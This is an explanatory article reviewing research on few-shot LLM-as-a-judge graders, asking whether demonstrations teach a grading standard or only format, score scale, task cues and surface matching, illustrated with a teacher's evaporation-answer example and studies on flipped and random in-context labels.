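# Testing whether few-shot AI graders learn a standard or copy their examples

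## What is a few-shot grader, and what could its examples teach it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to write text in reply to a prompt. Teachers, companies and researchers now use these models as graders, which read a piece of work, such as a pupil's answer or another program's output, and return a score or a verdict. The research literature mostly calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", and some authors call the grader an autorater. A standard is the rule or policy that determines which score an answer deserves, whether or not anyone has written it down. A rubric is a written statement of a standard.

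People who build graders often also put a few pieces of already graded work, called demonstrations, in the prompt. A prompt without demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with several is few-shot. Agreement with human graders often rises when demonstrations are added, and this rise is called the few-shot gain. The gain doesn't by itself show that the grader has understood the standard, because demonstrations also contain a lot of other information, and picking up any of it may improve the grader's agreement with humans.

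### What goes into the prompt

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common set-ups. In pointwise scoring, the grader receives a question, one response and some criteria, and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer to compare the response against.

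Demonstrations change the grader's prompt but not the model's internal settings. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example of such a prompt. It begins with instructions, followed by four demonstrations that each contain a question, a response and a finished evaluation. The prompt ends with the question and response to be graded, leaving the evaluation blank for the model to fill in. Because the model itself is unchanged, deleting the four demonstrations restores the original grader.

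A science teacher asks her class why a puddle dries up on a sunny day. Her standard gives one point for each of four ideas: the water turned into gas, the gas went into the air, the sun's heat supplied the energy, and the fastest particles escaped from the surface. She puts six graded answers into an AI grader's prompt. The three with full marks are long and contain the phrase "due to the process of evaporation". The three with low marks are short and lack the phrase. The grader could score most of the class correctly by looking for the four ideas, or by looking for length and the phrase. The second method is template matching, which means scoring an answer by its surface resemblance to the examples rather than by the standard.

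Programs scored short answers by surface features long before language models. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes early programs that used an answer's length and the keywords it shared with a reference answer.

The teacher's six answers come from the same class as the answers she wants graded, and most people get their demonstrations this way. For a test on short biology answers, *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) picked five positive and five negative examples at random from its training data. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a short-story grader that drew its demonstrations from a fifth of a set of 97 stories and was checked on the rest. The software framework *Autorubric* (2026) also takes its examples from a training split.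 Commercial tools do something similar without a split. In LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, a person corrects some of the grader's scores and the software inserts those corrections into later prompts, five at a time by default. Splitting the data keeps the same answer from appearing in both the examples and the answers to be graded, but the long answers and the stock phrase still appear in both.

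### Measuring agreement

Studies in this literature often use four measures, and the same grader can do well on one and poorly on another. Suppose a teacher scored four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. Grader A scored them 0, 2, 1 and 3, and Grader B scored them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Measure | What it captures | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of exact matches | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 0 ÷ 4 = 0% |
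| Mean absolute error | Average size of the miss, in points | (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Spearman's correlation | Match between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8 | 1 − (6 × 0) ÷ (4 × 15) = 1 |
| Kappa | Exact matches beyond what chance would give | (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.33 | (0 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19) = −0.23 |

In the Spearman row, the number after "6 ×" is the sum of the squared differences in rank, and 4 × 15 is n(n² − 1) for four answers. In the kappa row, 0.25 is the share of matches to expect if grader A assigned its four scores at random. For grader B that share is 0.19, because it and the teacher have only three scores in common. Studies with several ordered grades often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a three-point miss far more than a one-point miss. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890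 results on children's short answers, uses it as its measure.

Grader B puts the answers in the right order but scores each one a point too high, so subtracting one point from every score would make it perfect. Its fault is in scale calibration, which means matching the average and spread of human scores, regardless of which answer gets which score. Grader A uses the scale as the teacher does but puts two answers in the wrong order, so its rank-order agreement is imperfect, and shifting all its scores by the same amount wouldn't fix that. A few-shot gain in accuracy or kappa can come from fixing either fault, so a report that gives only accuracy doesn't show which one the demonstrations fixed.

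### How large the gains are

Adding examples to the prompt often has only a small effect on a grader's accuracy. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 29 grading tasks, from translation quality to the safety of medical answers. They put one example of each possible label in the prompt, using only examples on which the human graders had agreed. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Claude-3 Sonnet and by 1.14 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B.

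The averages hide large changes on individual tasks. Claude-3 Sonnet rose from 4.5% to 35.57% on the fluency ratings of SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. That task accounts for the model's entire average gain; its mean change across the other 28 tasks is about −0.3 points. Mixtral fell from 68.84% to 12.00% on the consistency ratings of the same summaries. Van den Burg and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow.

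They also tried a simpler method, which left the demonstrations out of the prompt and used a small set of human-graded items to fit a conversion from the model's labels to the human ones. The conversion only replaces one label with another, without using the summary itself. It raised Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy on fluency from 4.5% to 79.73%, far higher than the demonstrations had. So most of the disagreement between the model and the human graders on that task came from how the model used the labels.

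Those models are old now, but newer results are no more consistent. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models apply human rubrics to four datasets, with and without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations raised thirteen of the twenty Spearman correlations with human scores, lowered six and left one unchanged. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.56 on ratings of helpful replies, but only from 0.81 to 0.82 on dialogue, where it had little room to improve.

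Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, ran a cleaner comparison. Their graders decided whether answers to questions about human rights were in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The few-shot prompt was the zero-shot prompt plus four examples, which came from the same dataset and which the researchers then removed from the test. They print the counts of right and wrong verdicts, from which one can work out accuracy and kappa:

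| Grader | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Kappa, zero-shot | Kappa, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 89.2% | 89.7% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 89.5% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.6% | 88.3% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fanar 2 | 85.1% | 87.6% | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, shows why kappa is useful. Humans had judged about 81% of its items to be in line with the Declaration, so a grader that approved everything would be about 81% accurate, and Fanar came close to doing that. Adding the four examples raised the number of violations it caught from 110 of 428 to 185 of 409, and its false alarms from 16 to 48. (The totals differ because Fanar's safety filter refused some items.) Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mostly change how strictly a model judges and do little for its ability to detect violations. The counts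 are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also handles numerical ratings. For the sentiment of sentences, agreement was 0.963 to 0.964 whether the prompt was bare or included detailed instructions and examples. For toxicity, agreement rose from 0.910 to 0.941 with the detailed prompts. Much of that rise came from correcting the models' misuse of one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. In a third task, the models checked answers against a known solution. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors in which the grader passed a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The detailed prompts had more instructions as well as more examples, so we can't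 attribute any of these changes to the examples alone.

Adding more examples does not reliably help. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. The result mostly stopped changing after three to five examples, although two Gemini models were still improving at fifteen on one dataset. The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), examples covering all the grades gave lower weighted kappa than either a best-and-worst pair or a mixed set.

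Song and colleagues, whose example prompt appeared above, made an earlier and widely noticed case for using large numbers of examples. They had GPT-4o grade another model's solutions to 200 school mathematics problems. Zero-shot, nearly half of its ratings changed from one run to the next, but they became more consistent as the researchers added examples, into the dozens and beyond. GPT-4o also preferred the explanations it had written with many examples to those it had written with none. However, the evaluations in the examples were GPT-4o's own zero-shot ratings, and the study made no comparison with human scores. A grader can be consistently wrong, so the result is more useful as history of the idea than as evidence about agreement with people.

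### Five things a demonstration can supply

The least interesting thing the examples can teach is the output format. A grader that replies with a paragraph when the software expects a number will score worse. In one recent experiment, for example, the researchers counted every unreadable verdict as a rejection. A few demonstrations that end in a bare number can fix this, which raises measured agreement even though the grader's opinion of the answers hasn't changed.

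Examples could also teach a grader the score scale and the base rates, meaning how often each score occurs. The experiment just mentioned, from *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), isolates this influence unusually well. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed set of answers to questions about videos, while the researchers varied the mix of verdicts in its four demonstrations. Humans accepted 56.5% of the answers in one dataset. The grader accepted about 55% with two yeses and two noes in the prompt, and 86% with three yeses and one no. Kappa was only 0.195 with the yes-heavy set, no better than with the balanced sets. Three noes and one yes did not lower acceptance by a similar amount. The yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types, which weakens the inference a little, but the researchers argue that this difference is too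 minor to explain a jump of thirty points.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found a milder effect of the same kind in current models. One scored example in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the best of four responses by one or two points. An example from another category helped as much as one from the same category. A mathematics example, for instance, is unlikely to have taught the grader what a good safety answer looks like. However, the model itself had scored the example, so the experiment provides little evidence about what human scores might teach. By contrast, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a gain only while human-rated demonstrations were in the prompt, and rescaling the grader's scores to fit human ratings did not reproduce it.

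A demonstration can also act as a cue to a task the model has already learned in training. A model trained on thousands of marked science answers has a prior, the verdict it would tend to give from its training alone. The teacher's six puddle answers may do little more than identify the task as marking school science. Raad and colleagues suggest that three of their four graders gained so little because they already had enough knowledge of human rights. Where the cue does help, the knowledge behind the better verdicts came from training, and almost any sensible examples would have had the same effect.

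A grader can also copy scores from similar answers. If a pupil's answer closely resembles a demonstration that earned 4 points, giving it 4 points will usually be right. Copying becomes easier when software retrieves the most similar demonstrations for each item instead of choosing them at random. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which tested graders on finding leaks of private information, is an extreme example. Mean kappa against expert labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 and then to 0.59 as the prompt included more human annotations, a bigger gain than most. But the last step added people's annotations of the same response the grader was judging, so it could repeat their judgments without having learned a standard. The test was also small, with 60 responses.

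Finally, the grader could learn the standard itself. It might infer from six graded answers that the teacher counts ideas, which ideas she counts, and that she gives no marks for length or vocabulary. The other four possibilities can each improve the grading without the grader learning the standard, and a teacher whose future pupils write just like her present ones may not care where the improvement came from. She will care when a clever pupil gives the right ideas in one line, because a grader that has learned to reward length, for example, may mark that answer too low.

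### What it means to grasp a standard

High agreement with human graders doesn't show whether a grader has learned their standard. One reason, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), is that most tests of graders use standards similar to what a model would pick up in training anyway, so a grader can agree with people while ignoring its instructions. Asking the model to explain its grading doesn't show this either, since it can repeat the four ideas and still score by length.

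A grader has grasped a standard, for a given range of work, if its verdicts still follow the standard when surface features change, and if they change when the standard changes. Defining this by behaviour avoids guessing what happens inside the model.

Both halves are necessary. For the first, a full-mark puddle answer can be cut to "The sun's heat made the fastest water particles fly off into the air as gas." It still contains all four ideas, so it should still score 4. Alternatively, an answer can keep the length and the phrase but lose the science: "Due to the process of evaporation, the water in the puddle slowly soaked down through the many tiny gaps in the tarmac until the whole surface was dry." This answer earns no marks. Answers like these are conflict items, which look like demonstrations of one score but earn another under the standard, so a template matcher gets both wrong.

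A grader that relies on its prior may get both right, because any sensible marker of school science would. The second half of the definition is meant to detect such a grader. Suppose the teacher decides that an answer that leaves out the sun's heat gets no credit, and regrades her demonstrations to match. An answer with the other three ideas should now drop from 3 points to 0. A grader that still gives it 3 has been applying its own idea of good science marking, which happened to match the teacher's original standard.

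Grasp in this sense comes in degrees. A grader may ignore changes in length but still reward the stock phrase, or follow a stricter standard but not a more unusual one. Six examples also may not be enough to determine the teacher's rule. If every high-scoring example contains both the four ideas and the stock phrase, then "reward the ideas" and "reward the phrase" fit the examples equally well, and a human marker with no rubric and no knowledge of science could not choose between them.

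## Do language models learn a rule from examples, or match against them?

How a grader interprets six ambiguous examples depends on how language models use examples in general. Researchers call the use of examples in a prompt in-context learning. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights. They have studied it mostly on classification, in which a model reads a text and picks a label such as "positive" or "negative". Classification is simpler than grading, but it lets experimenters change the labels in the examples and measure how the model's answers change.

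This research bears on two questions. The first is whether a model uses the pairing of texts with labels at all, or responds only to the kinds of texts and labels in the prompt. The second is whether a model that does use the pairing extracts a rule from it or compares each new text with the examples. The experiments on labels support the claim that the model uses the labels, but not that it has learned the rule.

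### Recognizing a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt shows eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth review. A model trained on many reviews can label the ninth without checking which review got which label, because the reviews and the two words are enough to identify the task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call using examples to identify a familiar task "task recognition". In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels, which it can get only from the pairings in the examples.

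Pan and colleagues also write the distinction as an equation. With x for a text and y for a label, a model that only recognizes tasks satisfies

p(y | x_test, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x_test, {x_i}, {y_i})

The left side is the probability of a label given the test text and the demonstration pairs. The right side keeps the same texts and the same labels but drops the information about which belongs to which. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations should therefore leave such a model's answers unchanged. Most of the experiments in this area tamper with the labels in one of four ways:

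| Labels | What a glowing film review carries in the prompt | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "Positive" | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | "Positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition alone |
| Abstract | "1", if 1 stands for positive in this prompt | Learning a new mapping |
| Flipped | "Negative", while bad reviews carry "positive" | Learning a mapping that opposes the prior |
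| Uniform | "Negative", like every other review | The pull of the labels themselves |

Pan and colleagues compared gold, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using three families of models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. For the abstract condition, they removed all instructions and randomly reassigned numbers to classes for each prompt, because the models associated even "0" with "negative". With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points, but neither a larger model nor more examples improved on that by much. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples, though less steeply on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the gold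 labels.

Some evidence also suggests that recognition and learning rely on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Heads important for recognition attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while heads important for learning were in earlier layers and attended more to the item awaiting a label.

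Pan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the abstract condition. A model may handle the numbers by attaching them to a distinction it has already learned, such as good and bad reviews. They describe this as possibly an advanced form of task recognition. A grader could do the same with a teacher's marks, matching "4" to good answers and "1" to poor ones by its existing standard, without changing that standard.

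### The dispute over random labels

The argument about labels began a year earlier, when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that correct labels hardly mattered. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets, using two methods of reading off an answer and usually 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification. Some models kept more than 90% of the few-shot gain even when every label was wrong, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

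Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' texts with sentences from an unrelated source, performance usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when answers were read off in the ordinary way. The researchers concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. These are roughly the least interesting things a grader can get from demonstrations.

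Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages concealed large effects. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the prompt. Across 17 datasets the slope was about 0.31, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 percentage points. On a hate-speech dataset the slope was 0.815. The flattest slopes belonged mostly to tasks on which the model barely beat chance even with correct labels. Wrong labels could do little to lower accuracy on those tasks, so a null result there is weak evidence that labels don't matter.

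Yoo and colleagues also proposed a ratio that suits the study of graders well:

(gold − random) ÷ (gold − no demonstrations)

The ratio is the share of the few-shot gain that disappears when the labels are random. If accuracy is 60% without demonstrations, 80% with correctly labelled ones and 75% with randomly labelled ones, the ratio is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, and the other three quarters of the gain does not depend on which text got which label.

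Flipping the labels is a more demanding test, because recognition and learning then predict opposite answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true ones. A model with 90.3% accuracy would fall to 9.7% if it adopted the reversal perfectly, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models stayed roughly the same, and that of the GPT-3 family fell no lower than chance. Large models also did far better than small ones when the labels were "foo" and "bar".

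This ability to override the prior depends on size and also on training, which can weaken or restore it. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions. The tuned versions were better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. None of them fell below chance, whereas an untuned model fell to 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels restores the ability, even though the training included no flipped labels.

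*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) proposes that smaller models concentrate on the most important features of a task, while larger ones cover more features and are more easily distracted by noise. The result on size therefore doesn't necessarily show that larger models are better learners, since a model that benefits from following correct labels in its prompt can also be misled by mistaken ones.

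Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested random labels again and measured the probability that models gave to each label as well as their final choices. Accuracy misses some of the effect because a model can grow much less sure of the right answer and still choose it. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they didn't measure probabilities, used only 16 examples, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and because performance on some tasks may have been close to guessing.

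They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to identify which of two researchers on the team had written each of their private messages to each other. LLaMA-2 models did clearly better than chance, so they must have learned the mapping from the prompt. On other tasks, however, labels that contradicted the model's prior improved performance at first, but it then levelled off. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt.

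Together, these replies refute the general claim that labels don't matter, but they leave open whether models learn a rule or match against examples. In the private-message task, for example, a program that copied the label of the most similar earlier message might do well, because a person's writing style consists of surface features such as favourite words, punctuation and length. The program would then have learned a new mapping by matching alone.

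### Flipped and uniform labels since 2025

Newer experiments have moved to small open models, and one of their most striking results comes from an error in how a measure was defined. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight demonstrations with inverted labels. The paper's key measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model, and Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip the meaning of their labels.

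The formula for this rate counts a prediction only if it equals both the true label and the inverted label. For a positive review, the true label is "positive" and the inverted label is "negative", so no prediction can equal both. The rate is therefore always zero, whether a model reverses every label or ignores the demonstrations.

The paper also reports that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 90.4% accurate without demonstrations on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. With eight demonstrations with inverted labels, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, and it agreed with the inverted labels 52.6% of the time. This is close to chance, and about halfway to following the inverted labels completely. Accuracy was still falling at eight examples, the most the experiment tested. The demonstrations had less effect on two tasks with three possible labels, where the model agreed with the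 shifted labels on only 24% and 27% of items. Every prompt still instructed the model to classify the text in the ordinary sense, so the demonstrations contradicted the instructions as well as the model's prior.

Results on QQP, one of the eight datasets, are strong evidence for task recognition. The model had to say whether two questions mean the same thing. Its accuracy was 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled ones, and 71.6% with eight whose labels were all wrong. The demonstrations with wrong labels therefore produced about four fifths of the gain that the correct ones did. Following the wrong labels would have lowered accuracy, so the improvement must have come from something else in the demonstrations.

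*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including both transformers, the design behind most current language models, and models with other designs. Contrary to the finding of Min and colleagues, performance varied strongly with the share of correct labels. When the researchers flipped the labels consistently and scored the answers against the flipped labels, every model did better with demonstrations than without. This improvement is easy to achieve, because a model that knows the task will do badly against flipped labels until it sees some examples, but it does show that even small models shift their answers toward the labels in the examples.

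How far they move depends heavily on the number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the process with a formula. The probability that a model behaves according to a new concept after N consistent examples is

p = σ(b + γN^(1−α))

Here b is the model's starting log-odds for the concept, which is strongly negative if its prior makes the concept very unlikely. The second term is the evidence from the examples, which grows more slowly than the number of examples, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. With the made-up values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is about 2% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with sixteen and 88% with thirty-six. An experimenter would therefore report that the model can't learn the concept if they stopped at four examples, but that it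 can if they went on to thirty-six.

The formula closely predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B when the examples had it answer questions as various personas, such as a narcissist. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that models could take on within 128 examples. When they permuted the sentiment labels on financial news, a model learned that mapping too, but it needed substantially more examples. A 70-billion-parameter version needed far fewer examples than the smaller models to take on the personas, in some cases only a few. These results make it likely that the eight-shot studies tested models partway through a switch, although the levelling-off that Kossen and colleagues found suggests that some older models would never have completed it.

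Giving every demonstration the same label has a much larger effect than giving them random labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models without instruction tuning, ranging from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model read a short description and answered "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations had the same label, which was the wrong answer for the test item. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, and 0% or 1% in five of the six. With balanced labels, the same models scored between 51% and 86%. The smallest models were close to guessing even with balanced labels, so the clearest evidence comes from the largest, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%.

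The collapse was also abrupt, as Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were misleading. One correct demonstration at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0% back to 100%, while the same demonstration at the beginning had no effect. With four possible labels instead of two, uniform labels again reduced accuracy from at least 78% to 0%.

Liu proposes that a model treats the labels in its prompt as the complete list of permissible answers. When Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Measurements inside one small Llama model showed that its middle layers favoured the right answer before later layers overrode it.

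This is weaker evidence against learning a rule than it seems, because "always answer cat" is itself a rule that fits all eight demonstrations, and a careful statistician might adopt it. Liu grants that a learner weighing evidence could reach the same conclusion from uniform labels, and bases the argument on the nonsense words and the overridden answer instead. But a person who saw eight animals labelled with nonsense words would probably reply with a nonsense word too. The experiment does show how strongly the labels in a prompt can limit a small model's answers, even when the model has computed the right one.

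### Telling a rule from a resemblance

Psychologists were trying to tell rule use from comparison with examples in people long before language models existed. Someone who calls a new animal a bird may be applying a rule, or may have noticed that it looks like birds they have seen. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapted the psychologists' methods to machines. It defines rule-based generalization as relying on the fewest features that account for the labels, and exemplar-based generalization as relying on overall similarity to past examples, using many or all of the features. Template matching by a grader is a form of exemplar-based generalization.

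Their partial-exposure test separates the two with three examples. Each object has a colour and a shape, and the labels are invented words:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Green | Diamond | dax |
| Example 2 | Purple | Circle | fep |
| Example 3 | Purple | Diamond | fep |
| Test object | Green | Circle | ? |

At first, the learner sees only the green diamond and the purple circle. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the green circle could have either label. The learner's choice shows which feature it prefers, but not how it generalizes.

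Adding the purple diamond rules out shape as the deciding feature, because the learner has now seen one diamond labelled "dax" and another labelled "fep". Colour alone still accounts for all three labels, so a rule-based learner calls the green circle a "dax". The purple diamond doesn't affect an exemplar-based learner's judgement, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. The green circle is still half like a "dax" and half like a "fep", so this learner remains undecided.

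A wrong answer could also mean that the learner never noticed colour. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore include a baseline in which the learner sees only the green diamond and the purple diamond. Both kinds of learner should then call the green circle a "dax". They measure exemplar-based behaviour as accuracy in this baseline minus accuracy in the partial-exposure test. The difference is 0 for a pure rule-user and 0.5 for a learner that scores 100% in the baseline and 50% in the test.

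The test can be applied to the teacher's puddle answers, with colour standing for the scientific ideas and shape for the stock phrase. Her six demonstrations supply only the first two rows of the table. With those rows, a conflict item would show which feature the grader relies on. To find out whether the grader can extract a rule, she has to add the third row, a low-scoring answer that contains the phrase.

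Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the test on small transformers that they trained from scratch. The objects were strings of numbers with two parts in place of colour and shape. In one version, the model learned the three combinations during training, which stored them in its weights. It then applied the rule to the held-out combination every time. In the other version, the researchers first trained the model to learn from examples in general, in a way that favoured neither rules nor resemblance, and then showed it the three combinations in the prompt. The model split its answers evenly between the two candidate labels, as a pure exemplar-matcher would. It didn't choose the third available label, which rules out random guessing.

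So the same kind of network applied a rule when the information was in its weights, but matched against examples when the same kind of information was in its prompt. Chan and colleagues found that training can change this, so the result doesn't imply that all few-shot graders match templates. When they trained a small transformer on sequences whose right answer always required the rule, it also applied rules to new examples in its prompt.

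They then tried language models trained on ordinary text. The examples were sentences about coloured shapes with nonsense names. In one prompt, a red triangle and a red square were both "hib" and a blue square was "fep", and the model had to name a blue triangle. Colour accounts for all the names, so the rule gives "fep". In another prompt, the red square was "fep" instead, so shape accounts for the names and the blue triangle should be "hib". A control prompt left out the red square to measure how far the model already favoured colour over shape. An exemplar-matcher should answer all three prompts alike, because a red square shares neither colour nor shape with a blue triangle.

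The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, partly shifted its answers towards whichever feature the rule picked out. A 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly shifted at all. The rule's answer was the rarer label in both prompts, so a habit of repeating the most common label would have weakened this shift rather than causing it. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language has enough rule-like structure to teach models to generalize this way, but that only larger models learn to do so.

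Training data was also decisive in work on other tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and the researchers trained the models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Models trained on a narrow range could handle only functions from that range. Once the angle passed about 120 degrees, the models could handle every direction, including those not covered in training. A small model's failure to generalize from its prompt may therefore be due more to narrow training than to a limitation of transformers.

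Chan and colleagues' contrast between prompt and weights hasn't held fully in pretrained language models either. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained models invented information, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training of the weights). In some cases the models generalized better from the prompt, and fine-tuning sometimes led to surprisingly narrow generalization.

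Prompting seems to fall behind fine-tuning when examples are plentiful. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. With prompting, the 27-billion-parameter model reached 64.6% accuracy when 30 examples were available and 64.2% when about 150 were. With fine-tuning on the same examples, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.6%. The extra examples evidently contained useful information that the model couldn't extract from its prompt. On simpler language tasks, prompting often kept improving up to 10 or 20 examples, then levelled off.

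### What this predicts for graders

Most standards resemble something in a grader's training. For these standards, task recognition predicts that much of the few-shot gain would remain if someone shuffled the scores among the demonstrations. It also predicts a small gain where the prompt already describes the task well, which fits many of the results on graders so far. A large gain on a familiar standard needs another explanation, and the QQP result suggests looking first at how the grader uses the available scores.

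However, demonstrations of an unusual standard, such as the teacher's stricter rule about the sun's heat, oppose the grader's prior, as flipped labels do. With only a handful of them, the grader would probably apply her rule to some answers and ordinary science marking to others. More demonstrations or a larger model should make it apply her rule more often. Writing the rule into the rubric should also help, since the instructions and examples would then agree, unlike those in Krishna Kumar's prompts.

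Liu's results suggest checking which scores the demonstrations include. In the four-label experiment, when no demonstration was labeled "dog", the probability of that label fell to between about two thirds and a ninth of what it was with balanced labels. A grader whose six examples earned only 0 or 4 points may likewise be less likely to award a 2. The yes-heavy prompt's effect on a Llama grader looks like a milder form of the same effect. The risk is a particular concern when software retrieves similar demonstrations for each item, because similar answers tend to have similar scores and the prompt can end up with examples of only one score.

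Going by the partial-exposure results, larger models should rely more on whichever feature consistently accounts for the scores, and smaller models more on overall resemblance to the examples. But the objects in those experiments have two features, while a pupil's answer has hundreds, so a model can learn a rule that fits all the example scores but isn't the teacher's. Researchers test for this when they plant misleading surface cues in a grader's examples.

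None of these experiments used a model comparable to GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5. Task learning improved with model size and with more examples across several model families in work from 2023 to 2026, so that pattern probably extends to current graders. The collapse under uniform labels is much less certain to extend to them. Liu found that two instruction-tuned models still collapsed when they received the prompt as plain text. With the chat formatting such models normally use, the gap between uniform and balanced labels shrank to 18 points in one model, and uniform labels did better than balanced ones in the other. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning improved the learning of new labels but also strengthened the prior, and developers' training methods have changed a great deal since.

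Another difference is that the model had to produce a label at once in nearly all the label experiments, while many current graders write out their reasoning first. This lets them propose a rule, check it against each demonstration and discard it if it fails. A grader that did this would be much closer to the rule-user in the partial-exposure test than we would predict from its weights alone, provided its written reasoning determined the score.

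## Is the gain only a better use of the score scale?

Suppose the teacher's three good demonstrations earned 4 points each and the three poor ones earned 1 point each. These examples show a grader that her marks run from 1 to 4 and average 2.5. A grader that had been marking everything a point too low could use that information alone to correct its scores, without getting any better at telling a good explanation from a poor one.

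An improvement like this is pure scale calibration. Several recent studies suggest that such calibration accounts for much of the effect of demonstrations on graders, and simple algebra shows how it can lower a grader's error so much.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Take the difference between the grader's score and the human score for each answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, which always splits into three terms:

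mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − correlation)
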